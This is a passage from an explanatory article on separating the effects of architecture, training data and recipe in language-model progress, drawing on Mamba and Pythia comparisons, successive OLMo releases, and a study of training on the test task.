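| GPT-J | 2021 | Transformer | 402 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | Transformer | about 470 billion |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | Transformer | 20 per parameter, up to 257 billion |
| Pythia | 2023 | Transformer | 300 billion |
| RWKV-4 | 2023 | Recurrent network | about 300 billion |
| Mamba | 2023 | State-space model | 300 billion |
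| Mamba-2 | 2024 | State-space model | 300 billion |

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) compared their new architecture with Pythia and RWKV models trained on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and number of tokens. They averaged accuracy over several common-sense and science benchmarks.

| Model | Perplexity on the Pile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | 6.80 | 59.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.51 | 55.2% |
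| RWKV 1.5B | 7.70 | 54.3% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 6.22 | 63.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.73 | 59.1% |
| RWKV 3B | 7.00 | 59.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.51 | 61.7% |
| RWKV 7.4B | 6.31 | 62.5% |

Mamba 2.8B did better than Pythia 6.9B, which had about 2.5 times as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Mamba's compute multiplier over Pythia is therefore more than about 2.5×, and better training text can't explain the advantage.

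But the difference is not purely architectural. In separate runs on the Pile, with models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Gu and Dao also tested a stronger transformer with newer design details and higher learning rates, and Mamba only matched it. Much of Mamba's advantage over Pythia therefore probably comes from improvements that a transformer can also use, some of them in the training recipe. RWKV was also at a disadvantage because its developers trained it on passages half as long.

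A comparison of 8-billion-parameter models also suggests that the choice between these architectures matters less than the Pythia figures imply. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Mamba-2 and a transformer trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same hyperparameters performed about equally well. Mamba-2 had a higher average on the standard tasks but scored 1.37 points lower on MMLU.

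A single bad run could distort an architecture's constant. In Gu and Dao's comparison, the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, had a perplexity of 29.64, compared with 10.56 for a 130-million-parameter Mamba and 9.95 for Pythia 410M. A gap that large points to a problem in training or evaluation rather than a weakness of transformers. Pythia 160M's LAMBADA score also fell during the last third of training. A regression with no other information would attribute part of this failure to the architecture.

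Models trained on the Pile also allow a rough estimate of progress with the corpus held fixed. GPT-Neo 2.7B, from March 2021, averaged 56.5% on the same benchmarks. Mamba 790M, from December 2023, averaged 57.1% with about a fifth of the training compute. That is a gain in compute efficiency of about 4.8× in 2.7 years, or 1.8× a year, from architecture and training recipe together. At the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for all software progress, the gain would have been about 19×.

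The gap is what one would expect if better text contributed a lot, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, neither at the frontier, and was measured on benchmarks rather than loss. GPT-Neo was also one of EleutherAI's first language models, so the 4.8× figure may partly reflect the group's inexperience in 2021.

### Other shared corpora

A few other public corpora have trained more than one series of models, although some developers mixed in other text:

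| Corpus | Released | Examples of models and their training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | T5 (2019, about 1 trillion) |
| SlimPajama | 2023 | BTLM-3B (2023, 627 billion); a 2.8B version of Mamba (2023, 600 billion) |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Falcon-RW (2023, 350 billion); Falcon-7B (2023, 1.5 trillion, with other sources) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | SmolLM (2024, 600 billion to 1 trillion, with synthetic text and code) |

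Hugging Face connected several of these when it built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. It compared corpora by training the same Llama-type network on the Pile, C4, FineWeb-Edu and others. Mamba connects the Pile with SlimPajama. Public research models therefore form one connected group with several architectures and corpora.

Whether commercial models belong to this part depends on how finely an analyst labels architectures. Neither coarse nor fine labels provide the missing comparison. If every transformer has the same label, that label connects the private corpora behind Llama 3, Qwen3 and similar models, but the constant for each corpus also absorbs any improvement in transformer design that came with it. If each new design has its own label, those improvements get their own constants, but most commercial models become isolated, like D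 and R in the example.

### How much developers disclose

An analyst can link a model to a corpus only if the developer has said which corpus it used, and few large companies do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and companies that the index had not covered before. But companies had also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

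Exact counts of shared corpora are harder to find. Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models, 1,128 of which it classifies as notable. It records training compute for 38% of all the models and the number of passes through the training set for 22%. A copy on DataHub, a data-sharing site, also has a field for the training dataset's name, but Epoch AI's published coverage figures omit this field, so they don't show how many notable models have a known corpus or share one. A name would not be enough, because a company can name its corpus without releasing it.

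*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the imbalance in a smaller sample of 92 open models with public documentation. At least 22 of them are EleutherAI transformers trained on the Pile or its deduplicated version, and 17 of those are Pythia models. They provide plenty of information about the benefit of compute but very little about how the Pile compares with other corpora.

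### Short-lived corpora and changing contents

Developers tend to use a corpus for a few years and then replace it, so its fixed effect is correlated with release date. Suppose recipes improve by 1.5× a year, and developers use corpus P in 2021 and corpus Q in 2024. Without a date term, Q will seem 3.4 times as good as P even if the two are equally good. With a date term, the regression can't separate corpus quality from the yearly improvement in recipes if every corpus belongs to a single year. Models that train on an old corpus in a later year, as Mamba-2 did with the Pile in 2024, would help separate them, but they are rare.

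Links between corpora are most informative when researchers train the same network separately on several corpora at the same time, as Hugging Face did, because the date and recipe then also stay the same. But these training runs are experiments, so an analyst can compare the resulting models directly, and a regression across other releases adds little.

The regression also assumes that the choice of corpus is unrelated to ε. Developers may break this assumption by trying several combinations of architecture and corpus at small scale and releasing only the one that works best. The released combination would then look better than its architecture and corpus do on average.

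Models listed under the same corpus may also have learned from different text. The Pile comes in original and deduplicated versions, and in one without copyrighted material. GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B trained on it for more than one pass, while the largest Cerebras-GPT model trained for less than one. Falcon-7B and SmolLM trained on a mix of their main corpus and other sources. A regression could fit a separate constant for each version, mixture and number of passes, which would solve this problem but leave fewer models to connect the constants.

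Different tokenizers divide the same text into different tokens, which changes the perplexity per token. Gu and Dao therefore reported perplexity on the Pile only for models with the same tokenizer. Measuring the loss per byte of text makes comparisons across tokenizers fairer.

### Measured features in place of constants

An analyst can describe each corpus by measurable features, such as the percentage of code, instead of giving it its own constant. The regression can then compare two corpora even if no architecture was trained on both, provided that the features capture what matters about them.

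Liu and colleagues did this for their 92 models, which have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They recorded how much of each training corpus came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic papers, and how much was in English. They also recorded design details, such as how the network represents word positions. They then predicted each model's benchmark scores using a method that combines many small decision trees.

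Many developers had not published these percentages. To fill some of the gaps, the researchers had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another language model to sort them by type. For models with a known corpus, the proportion of web-like text in the output correlated strongly (0.92) with the proportion of web text in the training data. The method worked less well for code (0.68) and poorly for books (0.37).

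Adding all these features to model size and token count reduced prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On LAMBADA the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points, and on MMLU with five worked examples it fell from 4.0 to 3.5. Models with more code in their corpus did better at programming but worse on several language tests, and 15% to 25% code seemed to be a good compromise. Architectural details unrelated to size had only minor effects.

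The features improve the predictions, but this doesn't show that they caused the differences between models. Each model family has its own combination of features, so if some Pythia models are in the training sample and others are in the test sample, the features can improve the predictions just by identifying Pythia. The analysis also has no variable for release date. Newer transformers tend to share several design details and to be trained on better-filtered text, so the analysis can attribute the effect of the text to a design detail, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trends in both design and data probably affect their results, and that causal claims would require experiments.

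They ran a few such experiments, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of one corpus. The results largely confirmed the findings about code. They less clearly supported the finding that more web text makes models less truthful, since the loss on the truthfulness test was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%.

The estimated effects of architecture are small partly because the sample includes only dense, decoder-only transformers, leaving out mixture-of-experts and state-space models. The sample can show that differences among similar transformers matter less than differences in data, but it cannot show the contribution of larger architectural changes.

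### Two architectures on three corpora

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained both Llama and Mamba networks from scratch on each of FineWeb-Edu, C4 and the version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Including other researchers' released models, the study covered more than 6,000 checkpoints.

They plotted each version's loss on general text against its loss on benchmark questions. Models trained on the same corpus fell on nearly the same curve, even when their architectures differed. The area between two fitted curves was 0.22 after a change of corpus but only 0.02 after a change of architecture. Changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or optimizer settings also had effects of 0.02 or less.

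The Hugging Face models were an exception. They had the same type of architecture and the same corpora but fell on noticeably different curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which the network uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. If they are right, two networks that an analyst would both label "Llama" can differ enough to affect the results.

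The finding is that architecture hardly changes the benchmark loss a model reaches at a given loss on general text. The figures of 0.22 and 0.02 do not mean that data is 11 times as important as architecture for progress, because the curves relate one loss to another and leave out compute. If a new architecture reached every loss with a tenth of the compute, its multiplier would be 10×, but its models would stay on the same curve and the area would be zero.

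Some of their other results are more relevant to efficiency, because the models compared are nearly the same size and are measured after about 8 billion training tokens. The table gives the loss on the correct answers (lower is better) for models with about 420 million parameters. The average also includes two sets of science questions.

| Corpus | Architecture | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of five tests |
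|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Llama | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 | 3.88 |

Changing the architecture moved the average by at most 0.16, while changing the corpus moved it by up to 0.87. At this small scale, the choice of corpus mattered more than the choice between these two architectures. But both architectures are recent designs of similar efficiency, and the step from LSTMs to transformers was much larger.

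The effect of a corpus also depends heavily on the test. For Llama, moving from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowered the average loss across five tests by 0.74, but more than four fifths of that came from MMLU. C4 was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. A single constant for each corpus would hide this reversal, and so would Liu and colleagues' percentages, since both corpora consist entirely of web text.

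## Successive OLMo releases

Most regressions lack information about training corpora because few developers disclose theirs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models, so an analyst can list what changed from one release to the next. With the first model, described in *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), Ai2 released the corpus, the training code and logs, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, and tools that reconstruct which text the model saw at each step.

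Ai2 trained the OLMo 7B model twice, once on a cluster with AMD chips and once on a cluster with Nvidia chips. After 2 trillion tokens the two versions performed almost identically, so chance differences between runs are probably small compared with the gains between releases.

### What changed at each step

Four more 7B models followed: OLMo 1.7 in April 2024, OLMo 2 in November 2024, Olmo 3 in November 2025 and Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. The table combines details from *OLMo 1.7–7B* (Ai2, 2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026).

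| | OLMo to OLMo 1.7 | OLMo 1.7 to OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Dolma 1.5 to Dolma 1.7, with more sources, less duplication and a quality filter | New mix, over 95% web pages | Dolma 3 | The mix Ai2 used for the 32B Olmo 3 |
| Training tokens | 2.46 to 2.05 trillion | 2.05 to 4.05 trillion | 4.05 to about 6 trillion | About 6 trillion for both |
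| Architecture | Clipping of attention inputs; context length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens | New normalization (RMSNorm), applied to outputs instead of inputs; normalized attention inputs instead of clipping; finer position encoding; larger vocabulary | Attention to nearby tokens only in 75% of layers; context of about 64,000 tokens | Recurrent layers in place of that 75%; slightly narrower network |
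| Optimizer and schedule | Cosine instead of linear decay, cut short | New initialization; smaller epsilon in the AdamW optimizer; extra loss term; no weight decay on embeddings | Piecewise learning-rate schedule | Cosine schedule; larger batches late in training |
| Late-stage training | 50 billion tokens of selected text | Three runs of 50 billion tokens, with synthetic mathematics, averaged | New mix aimed at reasoning; science PDFs for long context | Extra filtering; two runs of 100 billion tokens, averaged; no position encoding in the long-context stage |
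| Post-training | None in the April 2024 release | Tülu 3 recipe, with reinforcement learning | Separate thinking and instruction-following versions | Part of the Olmo 3 recipe, plus tool-use data |

### From OLMo to OLMo 1.7

OLMo 1.7 scored 52% on MMLU, 24 points more than the model Ai2 had released two months earlier. Ai2 trained the newer model on about a sixth fewer tokens, so extra compute can't explain the gain.

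The corpus changed substantially. About 10% of Dolma 1.7 came from sources that Ai2 added to improve specialised knowledge and reasoning, such as arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and Flan, a collection of instructions with answers. Another 15% was code from a new source. Ai2 also removed near-duplicates, which cut its own selection of Common Crawl web pages by 48%, and filtered out pages that a classifier rated as low quality.

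The learning-rate schedule also changed. Ai2 trained OLMo 1.7 on 2 trillion tokens of this corpus and stopped while the learning rate was still high. It then lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens of selected text, including all the Wikipedia, OpenWebMath and Flan text it had. For the original OLMo, Ai2 had lowered the rate to zero over about 4 billion tokens of the ordinary corpus, and Groeneveld and colleagues found that even this short final phase improved scores. The second stage of OLMo 1.7 therefore combined two likely improvements, better text and a longer decay to zero.

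The architecture hardly changed. Ai2 doubled the context length and clipped some values inside the attention layers to keep training stable. In its release note, Ai2 credits the gain to data quality, the two-stage procedure and architectural improvements. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1.7-7B* mentions only the data and the staged training. Neither document says how much of the 24-point gain came from each change. This step comes closer than most to changing the corpus while keeping the architecture fixed, but it can't separate the effect of the main corpus from the effects of the selected late-stage text or the schedule.

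Much of the gain may also come from the test's multiple-choice format. MMLU questions have four options, so the original OLMo's score of 28.3% was barely above chance. When Groeneveld and colleagues fine-tuned it on instructions, its score rose to 47.3% with the same architecture and pretraining. The base model had apparently learned much of the relevant material but couldn't use it to answer multiple-choice questions. OLMo 1.7 could have learned this skill from Flan during pretraining.

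The fully post-trained versions' scores fit this explanation. The original OLMo reached 46.2%, and Walsh and colleagues report 48.9% for OLMo 1.7. The two studies used different test settings, so the 2.7-point difference is only a rough comparison, but it is far smaller than the gap between the base models.

### OLMo 2 and its web text

Walsh and colleagues tested the first three base models on the same ten benchmarks. They also tested DCLM 7B, whose developers assembled the web collection that makes up most of OLMo 2's corpus.

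| | OLMo | OLMo 1.7 | OLMo 2 | DCLM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 28.3 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| ARC (harder questions) | 46.4 | 66.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 27.7 | 67.5 | 46.1 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 58.8 | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| Average of all ten | 38.3 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

OLMo 1.7 improved most on exam-style questions and mathematics. It improved by only 2 points on HellaSwag and did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

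DCLM 7B, which used its own architecture and training recipe, matched OLMo 2 on MMLU and ARC with little more than half the compute. OLMo 2's gains on these tests therefore probably come more from its web text than from its new normalization layers. OLMo 2 did much better than DCLM 7B on GSM8K. Its late-stage training text drew on a 10.7-billion-token collection of mostly synthetic mathematics, which included GSM8K's training questions.

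Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 7B* attributes a 9-point gain on MMLU to the new data and staged training. It gives the original OLMo as the baseline, but OLMo 2 7B scored 35 points higher than that model and 9 points higher than OLMo 1.7. The explanation also omits the architectural changes and the near doubling of training tokens.

OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than OLMo 1.7, even though it did better on all ten benchmarks. Walsh and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the change of corpus. The larger vocabulary probably contributed too, because it raises the loss per token.

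### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

For Olmo 3, Ai2 replaced the pretraining corpus and the late-stage data mix and added a training stage for long documents. It also introduced a new benchmark suite, which makes comparisons with OLMo 2 less reliable. For example, OLMo 2 7B scored 31.0% on MMLU-Pro in the old suite, and Olmo 3 7B scored 37.2% in the new one.

For Olmo Hybrid, unlike OLMo 1.7, Ai2 mainly changed the architecture. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, the model can attend only to nearby tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent design that keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. They kept full attention in the remaining quarter. They made the network slightly narrower so it had about as many parameters as Olmo 3 (7.0 billion compared with 6.8 billion) and trained at about the same speed.

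Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and its loss on Common Crawl text with 35% fewer, equivalent to compute multipliers of about 2.0× and 1.5×. But Merrill and colleagues also changed the pretraining data, using an improved mix that Ai2 had made for the 32B version of Olmo 3. In preliminary runs, they trained the hybrid on the original 7B mix and saw similar trends early in training. That supports an architectural explanation, though it doesn't show how much the new mix contributed by the end of training.

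The learning-rate schedules also differed, especially later in training, and Groeneveld and colleagues warn that an intermediate checkpoint's performance depends on where it falls in the schedule. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents the matched training speed as a sign that the gains come from the architecture. The matched speed shows that the hybrid didn't gain by training more slowly, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the corpus or schedule.

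Merrill and colleagues tested both models before and after late-stage training, which makes it possible to compare the effect of that stage with the effect of the new architecture:

| | Olmo 3, before | Olmo Hybrid, before | Olmo 3, after | Olmo Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and technology questions | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
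| Other multiple-choice questions | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

In mathematics, late-stage training raised Olmo 3's score by 36.5 points with no change in architecture, while Olmo Hybrid's lead was at most 3.7 points. On science and technology questions, the two effects were about equal, with 3.3 points from late-stage training and 3.4 to 3.6 from the hybrid. The relative importance of data and architecture therefore depends heavily on the test. The late-stage gain includes the benefit of lowering the learning rate, so better data may not explain all of it.

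The long-document results cover three of the four combinations of two models and two methods of extending the context. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9% at 64,000 tokens. Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% with the same extension method and 85.0% with DroPE, which removes the position encoding. Of the 14.1-point gain, 6.0 points appeared with the extension method held constant, and DroPE added the other 8.1. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids especially well because recurrent layers already track word order. Testing this would require the missing combination, Olmo 3 with DroPE.

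How well post-training works also seems to depend on the architecture. After fine-tuning on Olmo 3's instruction and preference data, the hybrid still led Olmo 3 by 4.5 points on MMLU, but it scored only 10.1% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 23.5% for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues think that data adapted to the hybrid could improve such results. If so, comparing architectures using a recipe developed for one puts the other at a disadvantage.

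### A new family of small hybrids

Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, is a family of five hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* describes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and a three-stage recipe used for all five sizes. The average benchmark score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. A line fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicts the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

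This is useful for estimating the benefit of scale, since Ai2 increased parameters and training tokens together while keeping the recipe the same. It doesn't help explain the difference from earlier releases. Olmicro has full attention in 20% of its layers, compared with 25% in Olmo Hybrid, and uses no position encoding at any stage. The next main release may change the architecture again, since *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

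### Thirty changes and four steps

Full disclosure solves the problem of missing variables but doesn't provide enough releases to estimate their effects. Between the five 7B models there are four steps, and even a conservative count gives 30 changes:

- **OLMo to OLMo 1.7 (5 changes):** corpus, late-stage text, learning-rate schedule, context length and clipping.
- **OLMo 1.7 to OLMo 2 (12 changes):** corpus, late-stage text, averaging of late-stage runs, vocabulary, type of normalization, position of normalization, normalized attention inputs, position encoding, initialization, AdamW epsilon, extra loss term and weight decay.
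- **OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 (5 changes):** corpus, late-stage text, long-context stage, local attention and learning-rate schedule.
- **Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid (8 changes):** corpus mix, late-stage filtering, late-stage batch size, averaging of late-stage runs, learning-rate schedule, recurrent layers, network width and position encoding for long context.

This count leaves out training tokens and post-training, and it counts each new corpus as one change. Even if the effects simply add up, the five scores on a benchmark give only four differences from which to estimate 30 effects. The data are enough to estimate the total effect of each step, but not to separate the effects of the changes within it.

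Grouping the changes into corpus, architecture and recipe doesn't separate their effects, because all three changed at every step. An analyst who numbers the versions of each from 1 to 5 gets three identical variables. Adding benchmarks doesn't help either, because the effects differ from test to test. Each benchmark adds four differences between successive releases, but also 30 new effects to estimate.

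Thousands of checkpoints would add many observations, but those within one stage of a run all share the same architecture, corpus and recipe. They show how performance changes with more training. Checkpoints can show the effect of another change only if Ai2 made it partway through a run, as it did with the late-stage text.

### What Ai2's own experiments isolate

Ai2 tested some of these changes separately, which let it choose many of them sensibly. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text, one with the old tokenizer and one with the new. The new tokenizer raised the MMLU score from 34.8% to 35.2% and the average on a wider set of tests from 59.8% to 60.6%. This comparison isolated one of the 12 changes and found a small effect. Walsh and colleagues expect a larger benefit for bigger models and longer training, so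 the 0.4 points can't simply be subtracted from OLMo 2's 9-point gain.

Most of their other tests concerned stability. They counted spikes, meaning sudden jumps in the loss or in the gradient, the signal that updates the model's parameters. In a test designed to provoke spikes, the new initialization lowered the share of extreme gradient values from 0.40% to 0.03%, although the model learned slightly more slowly. Ignoring text with long repeated sequences also removed many spikes. Switching to RMSNorm made no difference.

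These experiments explain why Ai2 could train OLMo 2 reliably, but they don't measure how many benchmark points each change added. The scale of the test matters because a stability measure can appear to make no difference in a short, stable run but be essential in a long one that would otherwise fail. Walsh and colleagues also tested sources of text for the late stage of training one at a time, in short runs that kept the architecture constant. Other researchers have since used the OLMo 2 recipe in an experiment that varies architecture and corpus separately.

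The most thorough experiment was for Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues compared transformers, purely recurrent networks and hybrids, using the same text and optimizer settings for all three. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each model at five training lengths. They then fitted the Chinchilla equation to each architecture's 35 results.

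When they allowed all the constants to differ, the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the architectures. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the constant in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). With the other terms equal, the hybrid would then need fewer tokens by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

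The result is clear only if both architectures are assumed to have the same exponents. Without that assumption, the hybrid's projected loss at 10²² FLOP is 0.042 lower than the other architecture's, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The fitted curves project that a 7B hybrid needs 1.7× fewer tokens than a transformer to reach the same loss. Between the released 7B models, the token saving was about 1.5× on Common Crawl loss, so the architecture alone could explain all of it. The new data mix could still have helped or hurt somewhat, because these estimates are uncertain. The 2.0× saving on MMLU is harder to explain, because the small matched runs measured loss on text and on benchmark answers rather than MMLU accuracy.

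It is also uncertain how well the small runs predict larger ones. Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens grows with scale, from 1.3× at 1 billion parameters to 1.9× at 70 billion. But on benchmark answers, the hybrid's lead shrank from 0.078 bits per byte at the 60M size to 0.013 at the 1B size. The two findings are compatible, since further reductions in loss require more training as models improve, but the shrinking lead is a reason for caution. The hybrids in these runs also had more parameters than transformers of the same nominal size. The "760M" hybrid, for example, had 948 million.

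The choice of recurrent layer mattered as much as the decision to use one. At the 1B size, the transformer's loss on benchmark answers was 0.682 bits per byte. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers did better, at 0.669, but one with Mamba-2 layers did worse, at 0.698. A regression that gave all hybrids the same architecture constant would average these opposite effects.

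## Newer models and training data that resembles the test

The jump in MMLU scores from OLMo to OLMo 1.7 probably came partly from practice with multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested whether similar practice explains why newer models in general do better than older ones. They compared 56 models, gave every model the same practice, and compared them again. This let them estimate the effect of one kind of training data without knowing what was in each model's corpus.

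### Practice questions and leaked answers

Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to choose training data. The most direct way is to add questions and answers like the benchmark's. The pretraining data for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. It can also happen indirectly, as when Google and Meta chose the text mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive trials on benchmarks.

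Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when a benchmark's own test questions or answers end up in the training corpus, so that a model can recall them. A model trained on the test task, by contrast, may have seen only similar questions. Researchers agree that leakage is an error, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Both raise a new model's score at a given amount of compute, so both can look like algorithmic progress.

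### The regression with a cutoff date

The 56 models are base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The cutoff is November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention benchmark-like pretraining data at about that time. Twenty of the models date from after that month, eight of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. The regression for a model's accuracy A is

$$A_i = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C_i - c_e) + \theta N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

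r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c_e is the point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the others, so the coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. Like the release-date coefficient in a progress regression, θ combines the effects of everything that changed.

The newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K. Both differences are statistically significant, and moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

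Dividing the models by training language shows how easily such an indicator picks up something else. Models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. Chinese text is unlikely to have improved results on English tests by that much. The bilingual group overlaps heavily with the newer one, and its advantage also disappeared once every model had the same practice.

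### Giving every model the same practice

For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). They trained each model on three passes through the data. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the mathematics fine-tuning took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

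The gap between newer and older models then shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is not significantly different from zero. Older models gained far more from the practice, and many that had scored no better than chance improved by more than 10 points.

The researchers also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead vanished after further training of both groups.

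| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal practice (points) | Size of gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
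| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The ARC and HellaSwag results are evidence against leakage. Evaluators normally score these tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. The large gaps appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

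Scoring MMLU without listed options had the opposite effect, reducing the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. That lead therefore came mostly from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and much less from greater knowledge.

### From a date effect to a data effect

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the causal assumptions behind their method. Let T be the amount of training on the test task, which nobody can observe directly. Leaving out constants, a simplified version of their equations is

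$$A = f(C) + \psi N + \gamma T + \varepsilon, \qquad T = g(C) + \varphi N + \delta$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a total advantage for newer models of

$$\theta = \psi + \gamma\varphi$$

This is the omitted-variable problem again. The newer models' advantage is the sum of γφ, the part that comes from test-like data, and ψ, the part that comes from everything else. A regression on the released models estimates only this sum. Fine-tuning gives every model the same T, so the remaining advantage is ψ, and subtracting ψ from the original sum gives γφ.

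| Source of the newer models' advantage | MMLU, points (standard error) | GSM8K, points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like data (γφ) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Everything else (ψ) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

On these estimates, test-like data explains essentially all of the advantage. But the 95% interval for ψ on GSM8K runs from about −6 to +6 points, so up to a third of the original 19 points could have come from something else. The calculation also assumes that the practice brought every model to the same level of preparation, including models that started ahead.

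The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than architecture for these scores, because the older models kept their architectures and caught up after training on a small amount of text. But ψ also includes other improvements in data, such as cleaner web pages. If ψ is close to zero, these improvements contributed little to the scores either, so the result doesn't support a general claim that better pretraining text drove progress.

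The progress may still be real. A model that has practised on many mathematics problems may be better at mathematics, which is useful outside the benchmark, whereas skill at choosing among four lettered options is much less useful.

A small amount of training data that resembles the test can look like a large gain in efficiency. Without practice questions, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less. An analyst who knew only the models' compute and scores could easily mistake this gain for the effect of a better architecture.

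### Differences that fine-tuning could hide

Equal practice might remove the gap for the wrong reason, for example by damaging the newer models. At the standard learning rate, fine-tuning did lower the accuracy of seven newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for those models. They also gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' advantage on MMLU moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, still close to zero. They ran this check only with the multiple-choice data, so the GSM8K result is less secure.

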